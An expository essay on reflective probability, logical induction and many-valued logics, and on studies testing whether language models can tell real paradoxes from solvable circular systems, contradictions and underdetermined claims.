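Tarski ruled out a classical language with its own word for "true", but in 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a classical language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities. MIRI, the research institute whose workshop produced the result, calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in its announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

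Write P(A) for the probability that the system gives to sentence A. The system must obey the probability rules and also this *reflection principle*, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

For example, if P(A) is 0.62, the system must be certain that P(A) is between 0.61 and 0.63, and also that it is between 0.6199 and 0.6201. But it never has to be certain that P(A) is *exactly* 0.62.

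*Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* explains how this small error prevents a contradiction. For S, which now states that P(S) < 0.5, the possibilities are:

- **P(S) is below 0.5, say 0.4.** The system is certain that P(S) is between 0.35 and 0.45, so it is certain that S is true. But then P(S) would be 1.
- **P(S) is above 0.5, say 0.6.** The system is certain that P(S) is between 0.55 and 0.65, so it is certain that S is false. But then P(S) would be 0.
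- **P(S) is exactly 0.5.** The system is certain that P(S) is between 0.49 and 0.51, and likewise for narrower ranges. But all these ranges include numbers on both sides of 0.5, so the system never becomes certain whether S is true.

The only consistent value of P(S) is 0.5. If the principle used "≤" instead of "<", the system would have to be certain that 0.5 ≤ P(S) ≤ 0.5, and therefore that S is false, which would make P(S) equal 0. With "<", the system assigns a probability of 0.5 to P(S) being very slightly below 0.5. An outside observer can see that P(S) is exactly 0.5 and that S is therefore false.

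This doesn't yet show that one assignment of probabilities can satisfy the principle for every sentence at once. Any assignment has a list of true statements about itself, such as "0.49 < P(S) < 0.51". The proof has to show that some assignment gives a probability of 1 to every statement on its own list. A theorem from topology guarantees that such an assignment exists, but doesn't provide a way to compute it.

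MIRI presents this as an improvement on theories that leave some sentences without a truth value, because those theories don't limit how many sentences lack one. However, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a system obeying the reflection principle must assign probability 0 to the claim that it obeys both the probability rules and its own version of that principle.

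### Prices that settle at the threshold

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides an algorithm for a reasoner that revises its credences day by day as it proves more theorems. The credences serve as prices for shares in sentences, where a share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner's credence in a sentence is 0.4, anyone can buy a share from it or sell it one for 40 cents. The reasoner counts as a *logical inductor* if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

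Suppose a reasoner sets a price each day for a new sentence, "Today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents", and a share pays $1 if the sentence is true. At 40 cents the sentence is true, so a trader can buy a share and collect $1. At 60 cents it is false, so a trader can sell a share and never pay anything out. A trader could make unlimited profits if the reasoner kept making either mistake, so the prices must get closer and closer to 50 cents over time.

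The definition of a trader requires its orders to change smoothly with the price. A trader that buys at lower prices and sells at higher ones therefore can't switch abruptly at 50 cents, and at some price in between it does nothing. So a trader can't profit when the price is 49.99 cents, even though the sentence is then true and the share pays $1. Smoothness plays the same role in Caie's example of rough self-knowledge.

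The guarantee holds only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), gives the example of a claim that the reasoner will assign that same claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. A logical inductor's credence in such claims approaches 80%.

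Probabilistic reflection gives S a credence of 0.5, and a logical inductor's credences in sentences like S approach 0.5. That is also the right credence for a fair coin toss that nobody has seen, but there it reflects missing evidence, and looking at the coin would move it to 0 or 1. The program has nothing to look up about S, and its credence comes from the threshold in the sentence. If S mentioned 0.8 instead, the program's credence would be about 0.8 on the same evidence. A user who saw only that number might think the program had good reason to believe the sentence, even though a credence of exactly 0.8 would make it false.

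## Logics that record ignorance, vagueness and contradiction separately

A program that gives 0.5 to a coin toss, to a borderline case and to a sentence about its own credence uses one number for ignorance, vagueness and paradox. "Unknown" doesn't behave like a truth value, which is a problem for the obvious repair of adding it as a third symbol to "true" and "false".

### Why "unknown" has no truth table

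Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it. Let p be "the coin landed heads". A program that can't see the coin marks both p and "not p" as unknown. It should nevertheless give these answers:

| Sentence | What it joins | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| p or not p | Two unknowns | True |
| p or p | Two unknowns | Unknown |
| p and not p | Two unknowns | False |
| p and p | Two unknowns | Unknown |

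A truth table determines the value of an "or" sentence only from the values of its two halves, so it has a single entry for "unknown or unknown". When p is unknown, that entry can't be right for both "p or not p", which is true, and "p or p", which is unknown. Dubois (2010), in *Degrees of Truth, Ill-Known Sets and Contradiction*, uses this argument to show that no sensible truth table for "unknown" exists.

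In the strong Kleene tables, "p or not p" is undecided whenever p is undecided. A program that used these tables for missing facts would label "the coin landed heads or it didn't" undecided if it had no record of the result. This is only excessive caution, since the tables never make a false sentence true. The program can get the right answer by checking each possible case. The sentence is true if the coin landed heads and true if it didn't, so it is true. Supervaluationists do the same for vague terms, checking each precisification, or acceptable way of making the term precise. Checking every case can take a lot of computation, because 20 unknown statements give more than a million cases.

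Dubois thinks the mistake is to treat a description of the program's information as a property of the statement. The covered coin has landed one way or the other, and "unknown" means only that the program can't rule out either. Probabilities have no truth tables for the same reason. Heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5, but "heads or tails" has a probability of 1 and "heads or heads" has 0.5.

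Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, draw a general distinction between degrees of *truth* and degrees of *uncertainty*. Degrees of truth belong to gradual statements such as "the glass is full" and may follow truth tables, while degrees of uncertainty about statements that are simply true or false can't.

### A glass that is 0.7 full

Fuzzy logic is the engineering counterpart of the degree theory of vagueness. It grew out of fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. A thing can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 to 1, called its *membership*. If a glass's membership in the set of full glasses is simply the fraction of its capacity that is filled, a glass that is 70% filled has a membership of 0.7, and "the glass is full" is 0.7 true.

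Now suppose a machine behind a screen either fills a second glass to the brim, with a probability of 0.7, or leaves it empty. "The glass is full" gets 0.7 for both glasses, but almost everything else about them differs:

| | Visible glass, 70% full | Hidden glass, full or empty |
|---|---|---|
| "It is full" | 0.7 true | 0.7 probable |
| "It is full or not full" | 0.7 true (the higher of 0.7 and 0.3) | Certain |
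| "It is full and not full" | 0.3 true (the lower of the two) | Impossible |
| Effect of a closer look | None | Moves 0.7 to 0 or 1 |
| Chance that it holds at least half a glass | 1 | 0.7 |

Someone who needs half a glass of water to swallow a pill should take the visible glass. If she read its degree of membership as a probability, she would think she had a 30% chance of getting no water.

*Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces long-running controversies in artificial intelligence to this confusion between degrees of belief and degrees of truth. The two are still easy to confuse. Perello Nieto and Flach's handbook entry *Uncertainty* lists fuzzy logic among the early ways of handling uncertainty in AI, alongside methods that deal with missing information.

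Probability can still help explain where a membership comes from. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman defined vagueness as uncertainty about meaning, which a probability distribution over possible meanings can represent. Dubois and Prade (2013) accept his definition and build memberships from it in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a paper that dates from the 1980s. Suppose 30% of people use "young" for anyone up to 25, 50% for anyone up to 35 and 20% for anyone up to 45. If Mary is 30, 70% of them would call her young, so "Mary is young" is 0.7 true.

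Cheeseman concluded that a degree of membership is just the probability that Mary is young, given her age. Dubois and Prade object that if "young" had one fixed boundary, her age would determine whether she is young, and the probability would be 0 or 1. They allow that a degree of 0.7 can be the proportion of people who would call her young. That proportion describes how people use the word, and someone can know it without being in any doubt about Mary.

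Someone who hears only that Mary is young may wonder whether she is 30. The question has a definite answer, but he doesn't know it. If he knew nothing about her age beforehand, Dubois and Prade would call it *possible* to degree 1 that she is 20, to degree 0.7 that she is 30, and to degree 0.2 that she is 40. These numbers aren't probabilities, since they add up to more than 1. So the same 0.7 is a degree of truth when Mary's age is known and a degree of possibility when it isn't, and a program that stores only the number loses that distinction.

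None of this shows that vagueness follows truth tables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* gives an example from Williamson: "John is awake" and "John is asleep" might have the same degree of truth, and truth tables would then make "If John is awake, he is asleep" exactly as true as "If John is awake, he is awake". The entry also quotes the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who found it extremely artificial to attach precise numbers to sentences like "Picasso's *Guernica* is beautiful".

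### Belnap's four values

Belnap designed his logic in the 1970s for a computer that receives information from several sources and never deletes any of it. For each basic statement, the computer keeps two separate records: whether any source has asserted it, and whether any source has denied it. That gives four values. Suppose the barber's medical file combines a questionnaire with an old clinic record:

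| Statement | Questionnaire | Clinic record | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has asthma | No entry | Yes | Told true |
| He smokes | No | No entry | Told false |
| He is allergic to penicillin | No entry | No entry | Told neither |
| He was born in 1961 | Yes | No | Told both |

The computer works out longer sentences with rules that treat truth and falsity separately:

- "Not A" is told true if A is told false, and told false if A is told true.
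- "A and B" is told true if both parts are, and told false if at least one part is.
- "A or B" is told true if at least one part is, and told false if both parts are.

"He was born in 1961 and has asthma" is told true because both parts are, and told false because the clinic record contradicts the first part, so its value is "told both". "He was born in 1961 or is allergic to penicillin" is told true because its first part is. It isn't told false, since no source contradicts the second part.

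An argument is valid in this logic if its conclusion is told true whenever its premises are, even if some of them are also told false. This blocks explosion at the same step as Priest's logic. "He was born in 1961 or is allergic" and "he was not born in 1961" are both told true, but "he is allergic" is told neither true nor false. The two sources still disagree about the year of birth, but this doesn't affect the rest of the file.

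Ciucci and Dubois point out that Belnap's logic reduces to Kleene's if the sources never conflict, and to Priest's if they always give a verdict. Kleene's and Priest's logics both appear in the debate about the liar paradox.

Database researchers still use the four values. In *Queries With Exact Truth Values on Concept and Role Atoms*, Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko (2026) give the example of a university database in which Ann is both an associate professor and the head of the AI chair. Its rules are that heads of chairs are full professors, that no full professor is an associate professor, and that no professor is a course. In classical logic, these entries contradict each other, so they imply that Ann is a course. In the four-valued logic, "Ann is an associate professor" is both true and false, and it doesn't follow that she is a course. Bienvenu and colleagues add a way to ask for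 only the answers that are *exactly* true, which leaves out those that some evidence contradicts.

Another approach considers every repair, meaning every way of removing just enough entries to restore consistency. In Ann's case, deleting any one of the three facts about her and the chair is enough, and she is a professor whichever one is deleted. A cautious program can therefore answer that she is a professor without deciding which entry is wrong. Neither approach is always more cautious, since Bienvenu and colleagues prove that a query for exactly true answers can miss some answers that hold after every repair and return others that hold after none.

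### When four values give the wrong answer

Dubois thinks Belnap's logic repeats the mistake of giving "unknown" a truth table, and adds a similar mistake about contradiction. Consider four descriptions of the barber:

- Born in 1961 and allergic to penicillin
- Born in 1961 and not allergic
- Not born in 1961 and allergic
- Not born in 1961 and not allergic

One of these descriptions must be correct, but under Belnap's rules each is told false and not told true. For example, the clinic record contradicts the first half of "born in 1961 and allergic", and no source supports the second half. The sentence "one of these four descriptions is correct" joins them with "or", so it is also told false. A computer that answered questions by these rules would reject a statement that must be true.

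Wansing and Belnap (2010) replied to Dubois in *Generalized truth values*. Belnap had warned that his values describe what a computer has been told, rather than what is true, but the rules' answer is wrong even as a description of that. The clinic record counts against the two descriptions on which the barber was born in 1961, and the questionnaire counts against the other two, but neither source denies all four. The rules combine objections from different sources as if they came from one. A computer could avoid this by working out each source's answer separately.

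Belnap's scheme also assumes that sources only assert or deny. A source that is itself a Belnap computer might report "told both". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices*, a server that collects reports from such computers needs 16 values, and a computer that collects reports from those servers needs 65,536, but the same arguments remain valid however long the chain of computers gets.

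The four values don't distinguish vagueness from other causes of silence or disagreement, because they don't record why a source is silent or why two sources disagree. If one person labels a photograph of Tom "bald" and another labels it "not bald", the computer marks "Tom is bald" as told both. It marks the barber's year of birth the same way, although only the disagreement about the year of birth is about a fact.

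*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system with a similar difficulty, a Belnap computer that uses a language model as its source. The system prompts the model to verify a statement and, in a separate request, to refute it. In a test on a medication database with 228 stated facts and 712 inferred ones, it found 92 contradictions, involving dangerous inferences such as that opioids aren't addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. As Belnap intended, these contradictions didn't spread to the rest of the database.

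Allen and colleagues also tested the two requests on statements based on two sets of factual questions. The accuracy score was about 6 percentage points higher than when the model gave a single verdict. However, the system abstained when the two answers were inconsistent or uncertain, so part of the gain may come from skipping difficult statements.

One of their examples is "America was discovered in 1492". The model could not verify the statement, because indigenous peoples and Norse explorers had arrived earlier, and could not refute it, because it is acceptable as European history. Allen and colleagues describe this as incompleteness in the model's knowledge. But the model's replies mention the earlier arrivals and leave open whose discovery counts. Another historical fact wouldn't settle that, though asking what the speaker meant might.

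### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

A Belnap computer records that evidence exists but not how strong it is. *Dempster–Shafer theory*, named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, represents that strength with numbers. A reasoner distributes a total weight of 1 and can put some of it on a *set* of possibilities without dividing it among them. If the question is whether Tom has fewer than 7,000 hairs, she can put weight on "fewer", on "7,000 or more", or on "one or the other". Weight on "one or the other" is not committed to either answer.

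Her *belief* in "fewer" is the weight that supports it. Its *plausibility* is the weight that doesn't count against it, which equals 1 minus her belief in "7,000 or more".

| Evidence | Weight on "fewer" | Weight on "7,000 or more" | Uncommitted | Belief in "fewer" | Plausibility of "fewer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One fairly reliable report | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
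| A little on each side | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Plenty, evenly divided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A single credence would be 0.5 in every row except the one with a single report. In an example from Dubois and Prade, the belief in heads is 0 for a coin that nobody has tossed and 0.5 for a coin that has been tossed a million times and landed heads half the time.

Dempster–Shafer theory also represents ignorance with numbers that don't depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose a person who knows nothing about a horse race is asked whether horse 4 will win. If she divides her credence equally between "yes" and "no", she gets 0.5. If she learns that there are ten horses and divides it equally among them, she gets 0.1. In the theory, her belief that horse 4 will win is 0 and its plausibility is 1 in both cases.

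The theory is less good at separating conflict from chance. Suppose two notes in Tom's file disagree about whether he has fewer than 7,000 hairs, and each seems quite reliable. One note puts a weight of 0.9 on "fewer", the other puts 0.9 on "7,000 or more", and each leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The usual way to combine independent sources, *Dempster's rule*, multiplies their weights:

- Both notes are right: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is impossible
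- Only the note with "fewer" counts: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Only the note with "7,000 or more" counts: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- Neither note counts: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The rule discards the impossible 0.81 and scales the rest to total 1. That leaves about 0.47 on each side and 0.05 uncommitted, nearly the same as for the coin with a million tosses. But the coin's history is consistent, whereas at least one of the notes must be wrong. A program must also store the 0.81 to determine whether to look for a mistake in the file.

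### Evidential neural networks

An *evidential neural network* applies these ideas to classification. An ordinary classifier outputs probabilities that add up to 1, so it has to output something like 0.5 and 0.5 both for an unfamiliar picture and for a familiar kind of picture whose labels are disputed. An evidential network instead outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, and these amounts can all be 0.

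Suppose there are K possible answers, and let S be the total evidence plus K. The belief in an answer is the evidence for it divided by S. The uncommitted weight, K/S, is called *vacuity* and is high when there is little total evidence. *Dissonance* is high when there is strong evidence for competing answers. With two answers, it is twice the smaller belief. The network's probability for an answer is the evidence for that answer plus 1, divided by S.

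For a network that sorts photographs of men into "bald" and "not bald", the numbers might look like this:

| Evidence for "bald" | Evidence for "not bald" | Probability of "bald" | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 49 | 49 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Ideally, a photograph of a giraffe would produce the top row and a photograph of Tom would produce the bottom one. But careless labelling of men who are clearly bald could also produce the bottom row, so high dissonance doesn't show that a word is vague. The network also learns to output the "evidence" rather than counting observations, and nothing in these formulas prevents it from assigning 49 units to each answer for the giraffe.

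### Borderline cases and unknown facts together

The engineer Jonathan Lawry has developed a system that represents vagueness and ignorance separately. In *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases* (2014), he imagines a robbery witness who tells a police officer that "the suspect is short" is true to degree 0.6. It is hard to see what the officer could infer from that number.

Lawry gives "short" two height thresholds, say 165 cm and 172 cm. A suspect of up to 165 cm is short, one over 172 cm is not short, and anyone in between is a borderline case. People might disagree with a witness who testified that a man of 170 cm was short, but nobody would accuse her of perjury. Here "borderline" is a truth value and doesn't mean that anyone lacks information. An officer who measures the suspect at 170 cm can be certain that the suspect is a borderline case.

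Probability then represents what the officer doesn't know. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the suspect's height is 165 cm or under, a 0.5 chance that it is between the thresholds and a 0.3 chance that it is above both. Lawry records two numbers for "the suspect is short": the probability that it is true, 0.2, and the probability that it is not false, 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Field's method also gives 0.2 for "short", and it gives 0.3 for "not short".

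The officer might also be unsure where the thresholds are, since people learn words from examples and no authority fixes the boundaries. Suppose he knows the suspect is 170 cm tall. He gives a probability of 0.6 to thresholds of 165 and 172 cm, and 0.4 to thresholds of 160 and 168 cm. The suspect is a borderline case under the first pair and not short under the second, so the two numbers are 0 and 0.6.

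Lawry defines a degree of truth as the midpoint of the two numbers. The witness's 0.6 could then come from very different situations:

| Situation | Short | Borderline | Not short | Lawry's two numbers | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect is clearly short or clearly not | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The suspect is clearly short or borderline | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 and 1 | 0.6 |

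If the officer rules out anyone who is clearly not short, his chance of missing the suspect is 40% for the top row and zero for the bottom row. He can't tell from the midpoint alone which of these risks he faces.

"Borderline" isn't a kind of ignorance here, so the argument about the covered coin doesn't rule out giving it a truth table. Lawry mainly uses Kleene's, which makes "he is short or not short" borderline for a man who is borderline short. People who dislike that result can use supervaluations instead. In *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines*, Lawry (2015) proves that supervaluations are the only option that meets three conditions: the denial of a borderline statement is borderline, every classical logical truth is true, and classically equivalent sentences have the same value.

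The paper also notes that the mathematics of supervaluations is the same as that of a simple theory of possibility in which the third value means "unknown". The same numbers can therefore represent either vagueness or ignorance. For a suspect who is certainly borderline, Lawry's two numbers are 0 and 1, but in Dempster–Shafer theory a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 mean total ignorance. If a program using one system passed this pair to a program using the other, the receiving program would treat a settled borderline case as one that needs more evidence, or the reverse.

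Lawry's system does not record whether the officer's 0.2 came from thousands of measurements or from a guess, and it has no special value for two witnesses who contradict each other. It could be combined with Dempster–Shafer weights, but this would require estimating more numbers.

Paradox needs a separate test in all of these systems. If no source has mentioned the liar sentence, a Belnap computer marks it as told neither true nor false, just as it marks the barber's allergy. Kripke's rounds of assigning truth values leave both the liar and the truth-teller undecided. To recognise the liar as paradoxical, a program has to check whether any assignment of true and false is consistent, and then record the result under a separate label.

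| System | Can tell apart | Can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| A single credence | Likely and unlikely claims | An untested coin and a well-tested fair one; a coin toss and a borderline case |
| Three values with Kleene's tables | Settled and unsettled statements | A missing fact and a borderline case, if both get the third value |
| Fuzzy membership | Clear cases and borderline cases of varying degree | Different states of evidence about an unmeasured object |
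| Belnap's four values | Silence and disagreement among sources | A factual dispute and a dispute over a vague word; weak and strong evidence |
| Dempster–Shafer weights | Missing and evenly divided evidence | Chance and conflicting reports, once the rule has discarded the conflict |
| Evidential networks | Little evidence and strong evidence for rival answers, if training succeeds | Careless labels and a vague word |
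| Lawry's two numbers | A known borderline case and an unknown fact | A well-supported probability and a guess |

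## Tests of whether language models can recognise a paradox

A *solver*, a program that searches for a way to make a set of statements all true, can check whether a question has a consistent answer. It runs once with a claim added to the premises and once with the claim's denial added.

| Can the premises and the claim all be true? | Can the premises and its denial all be true? | Verdict on the claim |
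|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Underdetermined |
| No | No | Inconsistent |

Given the premises that all Tom's brothers are bald and that Jim is Tom's brother, "Jim is bald" is true and "Tom is bald" is underdetermined. Adding the premise that Jim has a full head of hair changes both verdicts to "inconsistent", because the premises then contradict each other whichever claim is added.

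*Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small language model trained to use a solver called Z3. In one problem about rabbits and turtles, Z3 rejected both a claim and its denial, so the model tested the premises by themselves and reported that they contradicted each other. A competing answer was "Uncertain", on the grounds that the premises didn't state that rabbits and turtles are separate categories. Someone who trusted that answer would look for another fact about rabbits instead of looking for a false premise.

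Some tests don't require this distinction. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) counts "Indeterminate" as the correct answer when premises contradict each other, and acknowledges that this is only a label for abstaining. A model could answer correctly without noticing the contradiction, and a model that did notice it might reasonably choose another label, since the prompt doesn't explain which to use.

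### Phantom paradoxes

Bae built 144 circular systems, in which speakers talk about the truth of each other's statements and every statement depends on every other, directly or through a chain. Of these, 56 have exactly one consistent assignment of true and false, 52 have several and 36 have none. In the prompt, Bae defined the labels TRUE, FALSE, UNDERDETERMINED and INCONSISTENT as in the table above, and told the models to use only two truth values and consider every possible assignment. Treating a statement as neither true nor false therefore couldn't justify the answer INCONSISTENT.

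For the 56 systems with one solution, INCONSISTENT is always wrong. Bae calls this error a *phantom paradox*. To find out what causes it, Bae compared each system with a *grounded twin*, which has the same solution but no circle. In the earlier circle of speakers A, B and C, for example, we could replace C's remarks about A and B with fixed values that agree with the solution, so that C's statement amounts to "false and true". C's statement is then false, which makes B's true, which makes A's true. A reader can now work out the same answers one step at a time.

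Four openly available models answered INCONSISTENT 31.0 percentage points more often on the circular systems than on their grounded twins. Their accuracy was 32% on the circular systems and 72% on the twins. Each model gave 112 answers of each kind, because each system came in two wordings:

| Model | INCONSISTENT on circular systems | INCONSISTENT on grounded twins | Correct on circular systems | Correct on grounded twins |
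|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69 | 5 | 19 | 79 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 62 | 49 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 9 | 34 | 93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 | 1 | 72 | 110 |

The models varied widely around this average. Llama-3.2-11B called many of the easy twins inconsistent too, and its gap of 13 answers could be due to chance. Qwen seldom made the mistake.

The models also answered INCONSISTENT on 64% of the circular systems that have no solution, but they did so on 43% of those that have at least one. If a user gave them equal numbers of both, about 60% of their INCONSISTENT verdicts would be right (64 out of every 107). If only one system in ten were a real paradox, the share of correct verdicts would fall to about 14%. A test containing only real paradoxes would not reveal this problem, because a model could get full marks by answering "paradox" whenever statements about truth form a circle.

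Individual answers were also unstable. When Bae reran 256 of them one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 stayed the same. The average gap between circular systems and twins barely changed, so the experiment is better evidence of a general tendency than of how a model will respond to a particular puzzle.

### Difficulty and unfamiliar wording

Circular systems are harder than their grounded twins, and perhaps models answer INCONSISTENT whenever they lose track of the reasoning. Bae tested this with *constraint twins*, which keep the logic of the circular system but don't mention truth. For the three speakers, a constraint twin could be a puzzle about three numbers, each 0 or 1. The first equals the second, the second differs from the third, and the third is 1 exactly when the first is 0 and the second is 1. The only solution is 1, 1, 0, which matches true, true, false.

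The models did even worse on the constraint twins, with an accuracy of 18%. But they answered INCONSISTENT 36.4 points less often than on the circular systems, and their most common mistake was UNDERDETERMINED. Difficulty doesn't explain the phantom paradoxes, since the twins were harder, and neither does logic, since the two versions have exactly the same solutions. The cause must be something about how the circular systems are presented.

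All four models gave the circular systems a slightly higher likelihood per token (a word or piece of a word) than the grounded twins. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that models reject text to which they assign a low likelihood (text with high *perplexity*). When Bae compared only circular systems and circle-free versions with similar likelihoods, the gap was 37.1 points.

This last figure adds less evidence than it seems to, because in 159 of the 171 comparisons the matched version was the grounded twin itself. Those comparisons repeat the original one, restricted to pairs that happened to match. Only 12 of Qwen's 56 systems had a match. Even so, the result makes strange wording an unlikely explanation. The word "true" doesn't explain the gap between circular systems and grounded twins either, since a version phrased in terms of bits produced about the same gap.

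Bae concludes that when models can't settle a circle of truth claims by following the references, they take this as a sign of contradiction. That rule of thumb works for the liar sentence but fails for every circle with a solution. In 15 of the 56 systems, guessing values and rechecking them eventually leads to the right answer from any starting guess. The models still called these systems inconsistent nearly as often as the others, so values that keep flipping don't seem to cause this judgement.

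All 144 systems are both circular and ungrounded in Kripke's sense, which makes it harder to show that ungroundedness, rather than circularity, is the trigger. Bae therefore added a small set of self-referential sentences, only some of which are ungrounded. Models answered INCONSISTENT 23.4 points more often on ungrounded sentences that have one consistent value than on grounded ones with the same value. However, the gap was 37.5 points where that value was "false" and only 9.4 where it was "true". The only consistent value of a sentence like "This sentence is both true and false" is "false", but the sentence asserts a contradiction, and a model may be reacting to that rather than to its ungroundedness.

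### Contradictions that models miss

When no statement refers to truth, models tend to make the opposite mistake. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) gave models 3-SAT formulas. The models usually answered that a formula had a solution, even in sets where almost none did. OpenAI's o1 did this somewhat less. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama3-70B correctly classified 53% of the formulas with a solution and 16% of those without one.

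The models' written reasoning suggests a cause for these mistakes. Models that wrongly reported a solution spent more of their reasoning checking candidate assignments and less looking for a contradiction. Testing candidates is a good way to show that a formula has a solution, because one success is enough, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every candidate.

Bae's results show the same reversal. Models correctly answered INCONSISTENT 64% of the time when the 36 real paradoxes were worded as circles of truth claims, but only 16% of the time when the same systems were reworded as constraints. On a few ordinary constraint problems with no solution, 3 of the four models' 32 answers were INCONSISTENT. So whether a model reports too many contradictions or too few can depend on the wording.

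Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave models a chain of statements about the distance and direction from one place to the next on an imaginary map. In 380 cases the statements couldn't all be true, and Lin and colleagues asked the model either to work out where one place lies relative to another or to point out the inconsistency. They also tested the models on a consistent chain, without asking them to look for contradictions.

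| Model | Wrong answers on the consistent chain | Contradictions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 58% |
| o1-mini | 6% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 2% | 99% |

The error rates average the east–west and north–south answers. The models that could follow a consistent chain were also the ones that noticed when a chain was contradictory. GPT-4o's 15% may therefore have little to do with its ability to recognise contradictions, since a reasoner that loses track of where the places are can't notice that the last statement puts one of them somewhere else.

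All 380 cases in the detection test were contradictory, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. This seems unlikely to explain o4-mini's result, given how well it handled the consistent chain, but the test can't rule it out.

### "Paradox" as a catch-all

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical examples. The model had to label each prompt "coherent", "contradiction", "paradox" or "underdetermined". Each example came in an original version, three rewordings and a similar but coherent version. For instance, the coherent version of "A barber shaves all and only villagers who do not shave themselves" described a barber who shaves villagers on request but doesn't shave himself.

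The model got 55.3% right. It chose "paradox" 58 times:

| Expected label | Prompts | Labelled "paradox" |
|---|---|---|
| Paradox | 32 | 31 |
| Contradiction | 24 | 12 |
| Underdetermined | 12 | 7 |
| Coherent | 17 | 8 |

The model recognised almost all the paradoxes (top row), but 27 of the 58 statements it labelled as paradoxes were not paradoxes. It also did poorly on the easier task of separating coherent statements from all the others. It got 82% right, but calling every statement incoherent would have scored 80%.

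Some of Lee's expected labels are debatable. "The previous sentence is false" counts as coherent, although on its own it doesn't specify which sentence it means. Lee also uses "underdetermined" differently from Bae. Bae uses it for systems whose consistent solutions give the statement in question different truth values, as with the truth-teller. Lee uses it for conceptual questions, such as whether a ship is still the same ship after someone replaces every plank. Another fact about the planks wouldn't settle that, but deciding what "same ship" means might, so Lee's label is closer to vagueness than to ignorance. Lee's 12 prompts of this kind come from only three examples, too few to show how well the model recognises such questions.

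### What internal states can and can't show

A model's internal computations might reflect a distinction that is missing from its answers. Researchers look for this with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Lee trained probes to separate coherent prompts from the rest and tested each one on examples not used in its training. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers that used only the prompt's length or wording reached at most 0.54.

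So the model's internal states carry some information about coherence before it answers. Showing that the model uses this information would require changing the states and seeing whether the answers changed. The probe also wasn't trained to separate paradoxes from contradictions, the distinction on which the model did badly. Every coherent prompt was a rewritten control, so the probe may have picked up some other feature of the controls. Lee found one internal feature active only for paradoxes, but it was active for just 9% of them, and Lee declines to call it a "paradox neuron".

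Bae used arithmetic statements to find a pattern in each model's internal states that separates truths from falsehoods. After a grounded twin, the state tended to lean towards the right answer. After a circular system, it didn't. It would be natural to infer that models report a contradiction *because* they haven't found a truth value, but two of Bae's other results count against this:

- After constraint twins the state didn't lean towards the right answer either, yet models rarely called those inconsistent.
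- Among grounded twins, the lean was clear only where one step settles the answer. Where several steps are needed, it was weak or absent. The gap in INCONSISTENT answers was 31.0 points in both groups.

These measurements also stop before the model writes out its reasoning, so they can't distinguish a model that works out the value while writing from one that never works it out.

### Training a model to find contradictions

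Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaSuite*, trained models specifically to recognise paradoxes. They used GPT-4o to generate thousands of paradoxes from 60 well-known ones. They kept 1,917 for which reviewers could derive both a claim and its negation, and used 917 of these for testing. Half of a model's score depends on whether it gives the right verdict about the contradiction, and half on two proofs, one starting from the claim and the other from its denial.

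OpenAI's o1 scored 77 out of 100, GPT-4 scored 70 and Claude 3.5 scored 65. Training raised the score of a small Qwen model from 60 to 80. But if every item is a paradox, as the selection rule requires, a model that always answers "contradiction" scores 50 without proving anything.

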